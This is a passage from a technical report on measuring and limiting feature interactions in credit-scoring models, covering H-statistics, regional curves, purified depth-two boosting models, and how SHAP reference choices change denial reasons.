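| −3 + 2ab | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 + 2a + 2b + 2ab | 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| −3 + 2c + 0.02ab | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |

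The denominator contains only the variation that a and b produce between them. In the third model that variation is tiny, but all of it comes from the interaction. Friedman and Popescu were aware of this, and suggested dividing instead by the variation in the whole score when an analyst cares only about influential interactions. The last column shows the effect of this change.

The second model has the same interaction as the first but a lower H, because its main effects enlarge the denominator. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, proved that H depends on main effects in this way. In one simulation, they cut a feature's main effect to a tenth of its size without changing its interactions, and its H with another feature rose. The average size of SHAP interaction values did not have this problem, although correlation between the features could distort it.

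In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees to simulated data with one true interaction. Two pairs of irrelevant features had higher H-statistics than the pair that truly interacted. Irrelevant features have almost no main effects in a fitted model, so a little noise can produce a high H, which may explain the result. Friedman and Popescu recommend comparing each H value with those from models refitted to artificial data without interactions.

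### Regional curves

ICE lines show that a feature interacts with another feature, and H measures how strongly. Regional methods show which applicants the different curves apply to by splitting applicants into groups with similar curves and drawing one average curve for each group.

The REPID method does this with a small decision tree. To study utilization, it computes an ICE line for every applicant and shifts each line to average zero, so that only its shape matters. It then tries every split on every other feature, such as file age above or below two years. For each split, it adds up the squared distances between the lines and the average line of their group:

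$$R = \sum_{g}\sum_{i \in g}\sum_{v} \bigl[f^c(v, x_{i,-j}) - PD^c_{j,g}(v)\bigr]^2$$

Here g is a group, v runs over the plotted values, and c marks the shifted curves. REPID keeps the split with the smallest total, then splits each group the same way until further splits bring little improvement. Herbinger and colleagues proved that the total depends only on interactions involving the studied feature. In −3 + 2ab, one split on b separates the rising lines for a from the falling ones and reduces the total to zero.

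Grouping works less well on real data. In a model of survival among 891 Titanic passengers, grouping passengers by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64 percent of the variation in shape among the lines for age. The groups' average curves still hid the rest.

REPID usually produces a different set of groups for each feature, which is awkward for a lender that wants to describe its model with a few customer segments. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to find one set of groups for several features at once. The extended method also works with ALE and SHAP dependence plots, and includes a test for spurious interactions. *Effector* (2024) presents a Python package that measures how much individual effects differ from each average curve and automatically selects the features worth splitting.

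Group labels still need to be interpreted cautiously. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), which presents a model with such groups built in, warns that a split may fall on either of two strongly correlated features. A method might divide applicants by the age of their oldest account in one run and by the number of accounts in another, yet produce similar curves.

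### Utilization curves by file age

The invented figures below show what regional curves add. They give the average log-odds score at five levels of credit utilization, for a population in which 30 percent of files are under two years old.

| Utilization | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −2.39 | −2.36 | −2.23 | −1.98 | −1.79 | 0.60 |
| Files under 2 years | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
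| Files 2 years or older | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.3 | 0.3 |

The curve for all applicants suggests that high utilization adds a moderate 0.6 to the score and never brings it to the cutoff of −1.50. For people with young files, high utilization adds more than twice as much, and the average score crosses the cutoff between 50 and 70 percent utilization. Utilization hardly affects the score for people with older files.

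These group curves differ slightly from a two-way plot. The two-way plot assigns a young file to every applicant, including people who have borrowed for twenty years. The group curve uses only applicants who have young files, so the edited records are more realistic. But other differences between the groups, such as fewer accounts or smaller limits, may explain part of the contrast. An analyst can compare the two plots to see whether file age itself is responsible.

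Practical guides recommend similar combinations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises supplementing partial dependence with ICE lines, two-way plots or separate curves for each level of a second feature. O'Reilly's *Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost* covers partial dependence and ICE alongside SHAP in a chapter based on consumer-finance examples.

### Uses for model validators and declined applicants

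Model validators, who check a model before and during its use, can use these plots to find a score that jumps sharply at an arbitrary threshold, a narrow spike that suggests overfitting, or a range where more debt appears to make an applicant safer. They need ICE lines for the last check, because an average curve can rise throughout while some applicants' lines fall. According to Xin and colleagues, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners already says in its guidance that insurers that set rates with tree-based models are expected to provide plots for each predictor.

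Validators should not rely only on plots from the model's developer, because Xin and colleagues showed that a developer can make partial dependence plots hide a feature's effect while keeping almost all predictions on real data the same.

The plots are much less useful to an applicant the lender has turned down. A partial dependence curve describes a population, so it contains nothing specific to the applicant. ICE lines describe the applicant, but a model with fifty features produces fifty of them, with no total to divide among the features and no obvious ranking. As explained earlier, ranking features by how far the score falls when each one returns to its reference value would count some joint effects twice and miss others.

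One-way lines can also miss the reasons for a high score entirely. In the earlier model, where either problem is enough for a high score, an applicant with both problems has two flat lines, which would suggest that neither feature is a problem. A two-way plot for that applicant would show the joint effect, but the lender would have to know which pair to plot and then turn the plot into a short written reason for the adverse action notice.

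## The case for limiting interactions in the model

The methods described so far are used to explain a finished model. A lender could instead limit the interactions before training so that an analyst can examine every one that remains.

### Rudin's argument and a reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for this approach. Rudin argues that a model doesn't have to be complicated to predict well, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, where boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

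Rudin also argues that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. This criticism fits approximate copies of a model better than it fits SHAP, whose values add up exactly to the applicant's score. But Rudin adds that even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful. This does apply to SHAP, since the three credit models with SHAP values of 2 and 2 respond very differently when an applicant pays down a card.

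Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions, possibly including credit scoring, whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Users of boosted trees reply that explanation tools already make their models clear enough. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues compared a traditional scorecard with XGBoost and other machine-learning models on 10,459 home equity credit lines. They concluded that, with tools such as partial dependence and SHAP, the machine-learning models could be about as interpretable as the scorecard and still predict better. They also noted that building a scorecard requires many manual decisions, which can introduce errors when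 there are many features.

This addresses Rudin's argument about accuracy better than her argument about explanation, because both of those tools can hide interactions. The comparison also left out models limited to main effects and pairwise interactions, which are often nearly as accurate as unrestricted trees.

### Limits on the trees

The simplest way to limit interactions is to limit tree depth. A tree of depth 1 has a single split, so its output depends on one feature. All the trees that split on utilization add up to one step-shaped curve, and the score is the sum of one such curve per feature. This is a generalized additive model with no interactions, so SHAP values describe it completely.

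Trees of depth 2 allow pairs of features to interact but no larger groups. However, shallow trees are less expressive. An ensemble of 100 trees can have up to 3,200 leaves at depth 5 but only 400 at depth 2. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends using more trees when the depth is low.

XGBoost and LightGBM also accept interaction constraints, which list the groups of features that may appear together on a path. If a lender allows utilization to interact with file age, and file age with inquiries, a path that has split on utilization and file age can't then split on inquiries, because no group contains all three. XGBoost's documentation suggested that it could, which would have allowed three-way effects. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023) read the source code and ran experiments for *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by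 Adapting XGBoost*, and found that the documentation was wrong.

Different branches of one tree can use different pairs of features. A lender can therefore allow every pair and grow deeper trees without creating three-way effects, because extra splits only add detail to the single-feature curves and pair effects.

Constraints can also keep selected features free of interactions, as Mayer did for two of the ten features in a model of insurance claims.

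### Explainable boosting machines and GAMI models

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how an explainable boosting machine builds its curves one feature at a time. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the scores, recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature. It may go through the whole list up to ten thousand times. Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters. Finally, it adds up each feature's trees to get that feature's curve.

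If the lender wants interactions, the algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. It screens each pair with a simple model that divides the records into four groups, such as young or old credit files with high or low utilization. It then fits small trees to the most promising pairs.

Models made of main effects and pair effects are also called GAMI models, short for generalized additive models with interactions. They include explainable boosting machines and boosted trees of depth 2. The boosted trees choose whichever split helps most at each step, while an explainable boosting machine fits the main effects before the pairs. Hu and colleagues warn that this order may not lead to the best model when main effects and interactions are correlated. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) therefore trains the two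 parts iteratively, using trees with linear functions in their leaves. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023), this method identifies interactions more accurately than an explainable boosting machine, while GAMI-Net, a neural-network GAMI model, gives smoother curves.

Another method, penalized logistic tree regression, produces a model closer to a scorecard. It uses trees with one or two splits to create yes-or-no features, such as "file under two years old and utilization above 50 percent", and gives each one a weight in a logistic regression. An interaction therefore has its own line in the model. Schwartz and colleagues fitted this model and an explainable boosting machine to Lending Club loans with ten features, 88.5 percent fewer than in the full dataset.

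### Rewriting a depth-two model

A boosted model of depth 2 is still a list of hundreds of trees. Yang and colleagues show how to rewrite it, without any approximation, as

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<k} h_{ik}(x_i, x_k)$$

Here μ is a constant, each g is a curve for one feature, and each h is a table for a pair of features. This example uses a model with two trees and leaves out the starting score. The first tree is the small one for file age and utilization used throughout this report. The second splits only on utilization, adding −0.1 up to 50 percent and +0.1 above.

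1. List every leaf with its correction and the conditions on its path.
2. Sort the leaves by the features on their paths. The second tree's two leaves involve only utilization, so they go into its curve. The first tree's four leaves involve both features, so they go into the pair table.
3. Add up the leaves within each curve and table. If the trees split utilization at several thresholds, the table gets a column for each range between them.
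4. Take the average of each row out of the pair table and add it to the file age curve. Then do the same with the columns and the utilization curve.
5. Shift each curve so that it averages zero, and add the amount removed to the constant.

The fourth step is called purification. The table below shows each cell at the start, after removing the row averages, and after removing the column averages. All four cells have equal weight.

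| | Utilization up to 50% | Utilization above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| File under 2 years old | 0.1 → −0.4 → −0.15 | 0.9 → 0.4 → 0.15 |
| File 2 years or older | −0.4 → −0.1 → 0.15 | −0.2 → 0.1 → −0.15 |

The row averages were 0.5 and −0.3. Moving their mean of 0.1 to the constant leaves a file age curve of +0.4 for young files and −0.4 for old ones. The column averages were −0.25 and +0.25, and the second tree's corrections bring the utilization curve to −0.35 and +0.35. For an applicant with a young file and high utilization, the parts add up to 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 1.0, the same as the two trees' total of 0.9 + 0.1.

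This result meets Rudin's standard because the explanation is the model itself. The explanation also covers all applicants, so a validator can review the curves and tables before the lender scores anyone.

### Why the split needs a rule

Before purification, the file age curve in this example was zero everywhere, although a young file adds at least 0.5 to the score at either level of utilization. The pair table contained the whole effect because the only tree that used file age also used utilization. An analyst could move any amount from a row of the table to the file age curve without changing any score, so the same model can be written in infinitely many ways.

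Some equivalent versions of a model seem to contradict each other. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this with two yes-or-no features in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. The earlier credit model, −3 + 4AB, can also be written in such ways. One version has no main effects and adds 4 when both problems are present. Another adds 4 for each problem and subtracts 4 if at least one is present. The first looks like a pure combination effect and the second like two strong effects that overlap, but both give every applicant the same score.

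Purification removes this ambiguity by requiring every row and column of a pair table to average zero. Any effect that depends on one feature alone must then go into that feature's curve. Both versions of −3 + 4AB become a constant of −2, main effects of −1 or +1, and a pair term of +1 or −1. Statisticians call the result a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition.

Measuring every effect from a reference record, as in earlier sections, also gives a unique split, but with a different zero point. If the reference record has an old file and low utilization, the small tree's joint effect is 0.6 for applicants with a young file and high utilization, and zero for everyone else. After purification, the joint effect is 0.15 or −0.15, depending on the cell. In both versions, high utilization adds 0.6 more to the score for a young file than for an old one.

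The averages also depend on how common each combination is. In the population used earlier, 30 percent of files are young, and high utilization occurs in 40 percent of young files and 20 percent of old ones. With these weights, the pair term for a young file with high utilization rises from 0.15 to 0.22, and the main effect of going from low to high utilization falls from 0.70 to 0.63, though the scores stay the same. Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should come from the true distribution of the data, but a lender can only estimate that distribution, and rare combinations are hard to estimate well.

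Skipping purification can produce absurd plots. In a model of California house prices, Lengerich and colleagues found that the raw table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. They also trained boosted trees to imitate COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Many of the main effects changed sign after purification.

### Reducing the number of pairs

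A depth-two model makes interactions visible but may still contain hundreds of them. Hu and colleagues reduce the number before training. They fit a model without interactions, rank feature pairs by how well they explain its errors, and allow XGBoost to use only the top pairs.

Yang and colleagues prune weak effects from a model after training. They tested this on a depth-two model of credit card default in Taiwan, fitted to 30,000 clients and 18 payment features. Pruning reduced the model from 18 main effects and 97 pairs to 15 main effects and 24 pairs, with almost no change in accuracy. An analyst can look through 24 pair plots in an afternoon. However, pruning changes the scores, so the lender has to use the pruned model to make its decisions. If it kept using the original, the pruned model would only be an approximate explanation, which Rudin objects to.

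*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* suggests that modelers can also use this kind of editing to reduce bias, by removing every main effect and interaction that involves a protected feature, such as sex.

### The Lund thesis

An exact description of a model may still describe borrowers poorly. In a master's thesis at Lund University, *Functional ANOVA for Inherently Interpretable Gradient Boosting in PD Modelling*, Kopelman (2026) examined how well such descriptions match both the model and the borrowers when the model predicts the probability of default (PD). Kopelman rewrote boosted trees of limited depth as main effects and pair effects, first on simulated data with known true effects and then on data on Polish company bankruptcies.

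The rewritten version reproduced the fitted model. In the simulations, it also recovered the true main effects and interactions well when the training data contained the target function's values. It recovered them less well when the target was a latent score, which the data do not contain, though the main effects were still approximately right. Lenders face this harder case because their records show whether a borrower defaulted but not the borrower's true log-odds of default.

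Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference in their own simulations with 15,000 records, where the fitted curves were jumpier for yes-or-no outcomes than for continuous ones. They attribute this to the smaller amount of information in each yes-or-no record.

In the Polish data, the main effects were more stable and easier to interpret than the interactions. A lender can rely on a pair table to show what its model does, but should therefore be more cautious about treating it as a fact about borrowers. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure uncertainty in the curves for single features without refitting the model many times, as was previously necessary.

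### Monotonic constraints

Lenders often want predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature rises. For example, more past-due debt should never lower an applicant's predicted risk. XGBoost can enforce this during training by rejecting splits that would move predictions in the wrong direction.

Such a constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect but still allows interactions. In the two-tree model, high utilization adds 1.0 to the score of a young file and 0.4 to that of an old one. Both effects are positive, so the model satisfies the constraint despite the interaction of 0.6. The constraint excludes only interactions strong enough to reverse the direction of an effect. These can be real, as in the simulated credit bureau of Sudjianto and Burakov, where an older file raises or lowers risk depending on utilization. A constraint on file age would have prevented the model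 from capturing that.

Individual terms in a monotonic model may also move in the wrong direction. For old files in the example, the pair term falls from +0.15 to −0.15 as utilization rises, but the main effect rises by 0.70, so their sum still rises by 0.40. Hu and colleagues explain that a purified interaction can never be monotonic, because its rows and columns average to zero. When features are correlated, even a main effect may not be monotonic. Validators should therefore check the direction of the whole score.

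These constraints have been hard to combine with an explainable boosting machine. In 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that lenders could adjust the machine's curves only after training, which might introduce bias and make predictions worse. Hu and colleagues instead train XGBoost with both monotonic and interaction constraints, then rewrite and purify the resulting model.

### Pair terms on a denial notice

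Even when a model is fully visible, the lender still has to reduce its output to a short list of reasons. For the applicant with a young file and high utilization, file age contributes 0.40, utilization contributes 0.35 and their interaction contributes 0.15. Yang and colleagues split the interaction term equally between the two features, which raises their contributions to 0.475 and 0.425. As they point out, these are Shapley values, so the notice would again contain one number per feature.

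The lender could also list the pair as its own reason, or treat the two features as one group. A pairwise model makes either option easier to prepare, because the lender knows every possible pair and can write the wording before the first application arrives.

Comparing the applicant with an approved borrower raises another difficulty. Suppose the borrower has an old file and low utilization, giving a score of −0.5, which is 1.5 below the applicant's. Subtracting the borrower's terms from the applicant's attributes 0.8 of this gap to file age, 0.7 to utilization and nothing to the pair, because both people have a pair term of +0.15. But if we start from the borrower's record and change its values to the applicant's, changing file age alone adds 0.5, changing utilization alone adds 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 arises only when both change. A lender that wants to report joint effects on its notices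 therefore has to choose between these two methods, even when it can see every part of the model.

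## How the choice of comparison changes the answer

SHAP calculates an interaction from the differences between several model scores, most of them for records in which one or more of the applicant's values have been replaced. The size of the interaction therefore depends on which replacement values the analyst chooses, and on whether the analyst measures the score in log-odds or as a probability of default. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicant can get interactions of different sizes, and even opposite signs, without either making a mistake.

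### Four ways to fill in an absent feature

As before, v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. Analysts usually fill in the rest in one of four ways:

- Tree path: follow both branches at each split on an absent feature and weight them by their training records, as TreeSHAP does by default.
- Independent draws: take the absent values from a sample of records, whatever the applicant's known values are, and average the scores.
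- Conditional draws: do the same, but only with records that share the applicant's known values.
- One baseline record: take every absent value from a single reference record, as in Baseline Shapley.

Independent and conditional draws have short formulas, where X is a random record and S̄ is the set of absent features:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] $$

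The table shows all four applied to the small tree for file age and utilization. In the population used earlier, 30 percent of files are young. Utilization is high in 40 percent of young files and 20 percent of old ones. The applicant, who has a young file and high utilization, scores 0.9.

| Treatment | Score with only file age known | Score with only utilization known | Joint contribution | SHAP values (file age, utilization) |
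|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.66 and 0.37 |
| Independent draws | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.60 and 0.42 |
| Conditional draws | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.57 and 0.46 |
| Baseline: old file, low utilization | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.50 |

The joint contribution ranges from 0.05 to 0.60 for one tree and one applicant.

### When equivalent trees get different explanations

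The tree-path method needs no reference data because the trained trees already store the counts it uses. That makes it fast, and Wettenstein and colleagues call it the most widely used version of SHAP for tree models.

Its main fault, described earlier for Friedman's shortcut to partial dependence, is that two trees that make identical predictions can get different answers. If the small tree split on utilization first instead of file age, every score would stay the same, but this applicant's joint contribution would fall from 0.22 to 0.16. The SHAP values for file age and utilization would change from 0.66 and 0.37 to 0.51 each, so file age would no longer be the leading reason.

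*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at the US lender Discover, gives an example in which two trees compute the same function of two features, but SHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for some records. The function outputs 2.03, 1 or 2, depending on the region. For the 27 percent of records with an output of 1, one tree gives the features SHAP values of −0.49 and −0.25, and the other gives −0.29 and −0.45. The trees score almost equally well on the criteria that training algorithms use to choose splits, so training could easily have produced either one. The researchers chose the numbers to produce this reversal, so 27 percent is not an estimate of how often lenders would see it.

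Filom and colleagues show that tree-path SHAP values don't approach the values from independent or conditional draws, even with a very large training set. The tree-path values match those from independent draws when the features are independent, but credit features rarely are.

### Independent draws and unrealistic records

With independent draws, the explanation depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so equivalent trees get the same explanation and a feature that the model ignores gets a value of zero. The method takes longer to run, because computing time grows in proportion to the number of reference records. A small sample saves time but gives noisier values. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP library's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 records. They also found a faster method for CatBoost models, whose trees use the same split at every node on a level.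 A lender can compute the values once for every leaf, using the whole training set, and look them up for each applicant.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that independent draws suit a bank explaining its own model. They fitted a logistic regression to Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with the population average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws than from conditional ones. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the SHAP value from independent draws is exactly the amount by which the score falls when that feature moves to its average. The model also had no interactions, so the test provides little evidence about boosted trees.

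The usual objection to drawing features independently is that it creates records that could not exist. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a credit example in which only applicants without good credit can fail a check. Drawing the two features separately produces some applicants with good credit and a failed check. The example's model has no output for them, so the SHAP values are undefined. A boosted model would not expose this problem, because its trees return a score for any combination of values, including ones absent from the training data.

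How much this matters depends on how the model behaves on such records, which is hard to test with real data because nobody can observe whether an impossible borrower defaults. Sudjianto and Burakov tested it in a simulated credit bureau, where they knew the true risk of every record. The XGBoost model's typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds on records that mixed a declined applicant's values with an approved applicant's, and 0.23 to 0.30 on the declined applicants' unmixed records. Mixing therefore did little harm there, but they always replaced related fields together, and real credit files have more complicated dependencies. *RelShap* (2026) takes a different precaution and fills in absent values only in ways consistent with known relations between fields.

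### What conditional draws measure

Conditional draws avoid most impossible records by using only people who resemble the applicant in the known features. They are useful for studying borrowers or finding features that stand in for one another. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality without body mass index. Conditional SHAP still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. A lender could use the same method to look for signs that its model uses substitutes for a characteristic the lender deliberately left out, although a simple correlation analysis might also reveal them.

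The corresponding fault is that correlation in the data can look like an interaction in the model. In the three earlier models of a short file (A) and high utilization (B), an applicant with both problems scores 1. If half of all applicants have both problems and the rest have neither, knowing about either problem reveals the other, so v is −1 with nothing known and 1 in every other case. The joint contribution is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 for all three models, including the additive one. With independent draws, it is 0 for the additive model, 2 for the model where both problems are needed, and −2 for the model where either is enough.

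The three models differ only in how they score people with exactly one problem, and no such people exist in this population. Whether that difference matters is central to the dispute over unrealistic records. An analyst who cares only about the borrowers in this population can reasonably ignore it, but a model validator can't, because the next applicant may be the first to have a short file and low utilization.

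Conditional draws are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, every feature gets the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Analysts can instead average over people with similar values, but the result then depends on how similar the values must be.

Michiels and colleagues think different readers need related features to be treated differently. A model that predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone does not directly use obesity, but losing weight may lower a patient's heart rate and therefore their predicted risk. The researchers therefore split each conditional SHAP value into a direct effect and an effect through related features. The two parts add up to the usual total only when combined.

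### The size of one interaction

A single baseline record is the easiest reference to check, because an analyst can inspect it, make the substitutions and reproduce every score. Baseline Shapley also has the uniqueness result described earlier. But the explanation depends entirely on which record is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model x₁x₂ and explains a record with both features at 1. Each feature gets half the credit if both are 0 in the baseline, but x₂ gets all of it if x₁ is already 1 there.

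The interaction in the credit model −3 + 4AB also depends on the baseline. For an applicant with both problems, it is 4 when the baseline is a clean record. If the baseline already has a short file, the applicant differs from it only in utilization. The score still rises by 4, but SHAP attributes the whole increase to utilization and the interaction is zero. In any model, a pair of features has no joint contribution if the applicant and the baseline share a value for either feature.

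Now compare the applicant with a population in which each problem occurs independently with frequency p. The average scores are −3 + 4p² with neither feature known and −3 + 4p with one known, so the interaction is

$$1 - 2(-3 + 4p) + (-3 + 4p^2) = 4(1-p)^2$$

A share (1 − p)² of the population has neither problem. Each of these references contributes an interaction of 4, and the rest contribute zero.

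| Reference | Main effect of each problem | Interaction | SHAP value of each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Population with p = 0.1 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 1.98 |
| Population with p = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Population with p = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

At p = 0.5, the interaction shrinks from 4 to 1, although the model is the same and the applicant still needs to correct only one problem to return to −3. An analyst may therefore report that a model has "weak interactions" only because they compared risky applicants with a risky population.

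### Log-odds or probability

The additive model −3 + 2A + 2B has no interaction in log-odds. Its scores are −3 with neither problem, −1 with one and 1 with both, which correspond to default probabilities of 4.7, 26.9 and 73.1 percent. Compared with a clean record, each problem alone adds 22.2 percentage points and both together add 68.4, about 24 more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction comes entirely from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. At low probabilities, the same increase in log-odds adds more percentage points when the starting risk is higher.

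An interaction can also appear in log-odds but not in probability. If the two problems together raised the score only to −0.04, the interaction would be −1.04 in log-odds. It would be zero in probability, because a score of −0.04 corresponds to 49 percent, the same result as adding the two separate increases of 22.2 points to the baseline. A lender could describe the same model as having overlapping risk factors or no interaction, depending on the scale.

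The scale matters again when an analyst averages over a reference group. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

Log-odds suit questions about how a boosted model works because the model adds up its trees' outputs on that scale. For questions about money, probability is more suitable, since a lender's expected loss on a loan of a given size rises in proportion to the chance of default. A lender can stretch or shift the log-odds scale to convert the score to points without changing the ranking of reasons, because every SHAP value changes by the same factor if the references stay the same.

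### A simulated credit bureau

Sudjianto and Burakov's study, published in October 2026, most directly tests how much the reference matters for credit decisions. They generated applicants from three hidden traits (financial stress, credit maturity and how actively a person seeks credit) and gave each six groups of features: revolving credit, delinquency, file age, credit seeking, installment debt and public records. Their risk formula sets the true log-odds of default, and 8.7 percent of applicants default. They repeated the experiment five times with 300,000 new records.

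The formula includes the interaction between file age and utilization mentioned earlier. With u for utilization, from 0 to 1, and τ for a number close to 1 for very young files and close to 0 for files well over four years old, the relevant part is

$$(2.6 - 3.4\,\tau)\,u + u^2 + 0.6\,\tau$$

Moving from an old file to a very young one therefore changes the score by 0.6 − 3.4u, where u is utilization. The move adds 0.6 at zero utilization and subtracts 1.1 at 50 percent. The effect changes sign at about 18 percent. The researchers built in this reversal to test their methods and don't claim that young files reduce risk in real lending.

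They trained an XGBoost model, declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants, and explained 400 of these decisions in each repetition with Baseline Shapley on the six groups. All the references were approved applicants within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff. One set of explanations used 50 references drawn at random from this range. The other used the 50 most similar to the declined applicant, meaning those who shared a leaf with that applicant in the most trees.

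Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32 percent of declined applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for about 7 percent. The change of references most often moved the leading reason from delinquency to revolving credit (11 percent of applicants), and 5 percent moved the other way. *RelShap* describes the choice of reference data as negligible, but that claim covers only the choice between the training set and the full dataset, which come from the same population. Sudjianto and Burakov's two sets had similar scores but contained different kinds of borrowers.

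### One applicant, two leading reasons

The researchers illustrate the effect with an applicant who has one account at least 90 days past due and uses 53 percent of a $30,809 limit. The reference columns show averages over 50 people.

| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
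| Age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Share of gap: delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share of gap: revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share of gap: file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Share of gap: other three groups | | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references use as much of their credit as the applicant but have far fewer late payments, so delinquency explains the gap. The similar references all have some delinquency but use much less of their credit, so revolving credit becomes the main explanation. Both lists account for the whole gap. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was the largest of its kind, so most changes are smaller.

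The share of 0.40 for file age, also mentioned earlier, comes from the built-in interaction. Under the true formula, Baseline Shapley gives file age

$$\bigl[\tau(x) - \tau(r)\bigr]\,\bigl[0.6 - 1.7\,(u(x) + u(r))\bigr]$$

where x is the applicant and r is a reference. Consider a reference with a very young file and the same 53 percent utilization. The applicant's τ is about 0 and the reference's is about 1, so file age gets about 1.2. Since the two utilizations are equal, the joint contribution is zero. An analyst who measured interactions separately would therefore find none against this reference, even though the interaction is the reason that an old file counts against the applicant.

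### Conditional evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov also propose a separate measure that doesn't involve approved applicants. Conditional weight of evidence compares the default risk given the full record with the risk given everything except one group of features:

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j})$$

Here logit converts a probability to log-odds, and the subscript −j means that group j is left out. If people with the same remaining record default 10 percent of the time, and the applicant's revolving credit raises that to 20 percent, the evidence from revolving credit is 0.81. Leaving out revolving credit means averaging over the balances and limits of people whose records otherwise match, not setting the balance to zero.

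For the applicant in the table, the true values are 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. Revolving credit therefore signals a higher risk of default, yet its share of the gap against the random references is −0.07. The 1.05 and the −0.07 measure different things, and the researchers warn that conditional evidence is not a reason for a denial.

They estimated it most accurately by training a second set of trees to predict the full model's probabilities without that group. The typical error was 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 when they trained the second set on actual defaults. This method also recovered the interaction. Among people with utilization above 50 percent, the true evidence from file age averaged −0.45 for files under four years old and 0.25 for older ones. The estimates were −0.41 and 0.23, while the standard scorecard values were 0.08 and 0.00.

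Conditional evidence values generally don't add up to the total evidence. If two fields record the same late payment, each adds zero evidence once the other is known, even though the late payment matters. If two features are informative only in combination, each gets credit for all of their joint information. For declined applicants, the values added up to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, while the total evidence was between 1.39 and 1.58. Averaging over all orders in which the groups could become known, as SHAP does, makes the values add up to the total, but they then include shared information again.

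This measure also depends on which population is used. A lender observes defaults only among people who received loans. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy had accepted 69 percent of applicants. For people the current model declines, measuring evidence among accepted borrowers instead of all applicants raised the value for delinquency by 0.74 on average and the value for revolving credit by 0.54.

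### The FICO home equity data

The researchers then applied their methods to 9,443 real home equity credit lines from a public FICO dataset. They divided 21 features into six groups and set a cutoff that approved half of the applicants, so the "declines" are not real lending decisions. Delinquency had the largest share for 39 percent of declined applicants and revolving credit for 32 percent. The average shares of 0.37 and 0.36 were fairly close to the average conditional evidence of 0.30 and 0.33.

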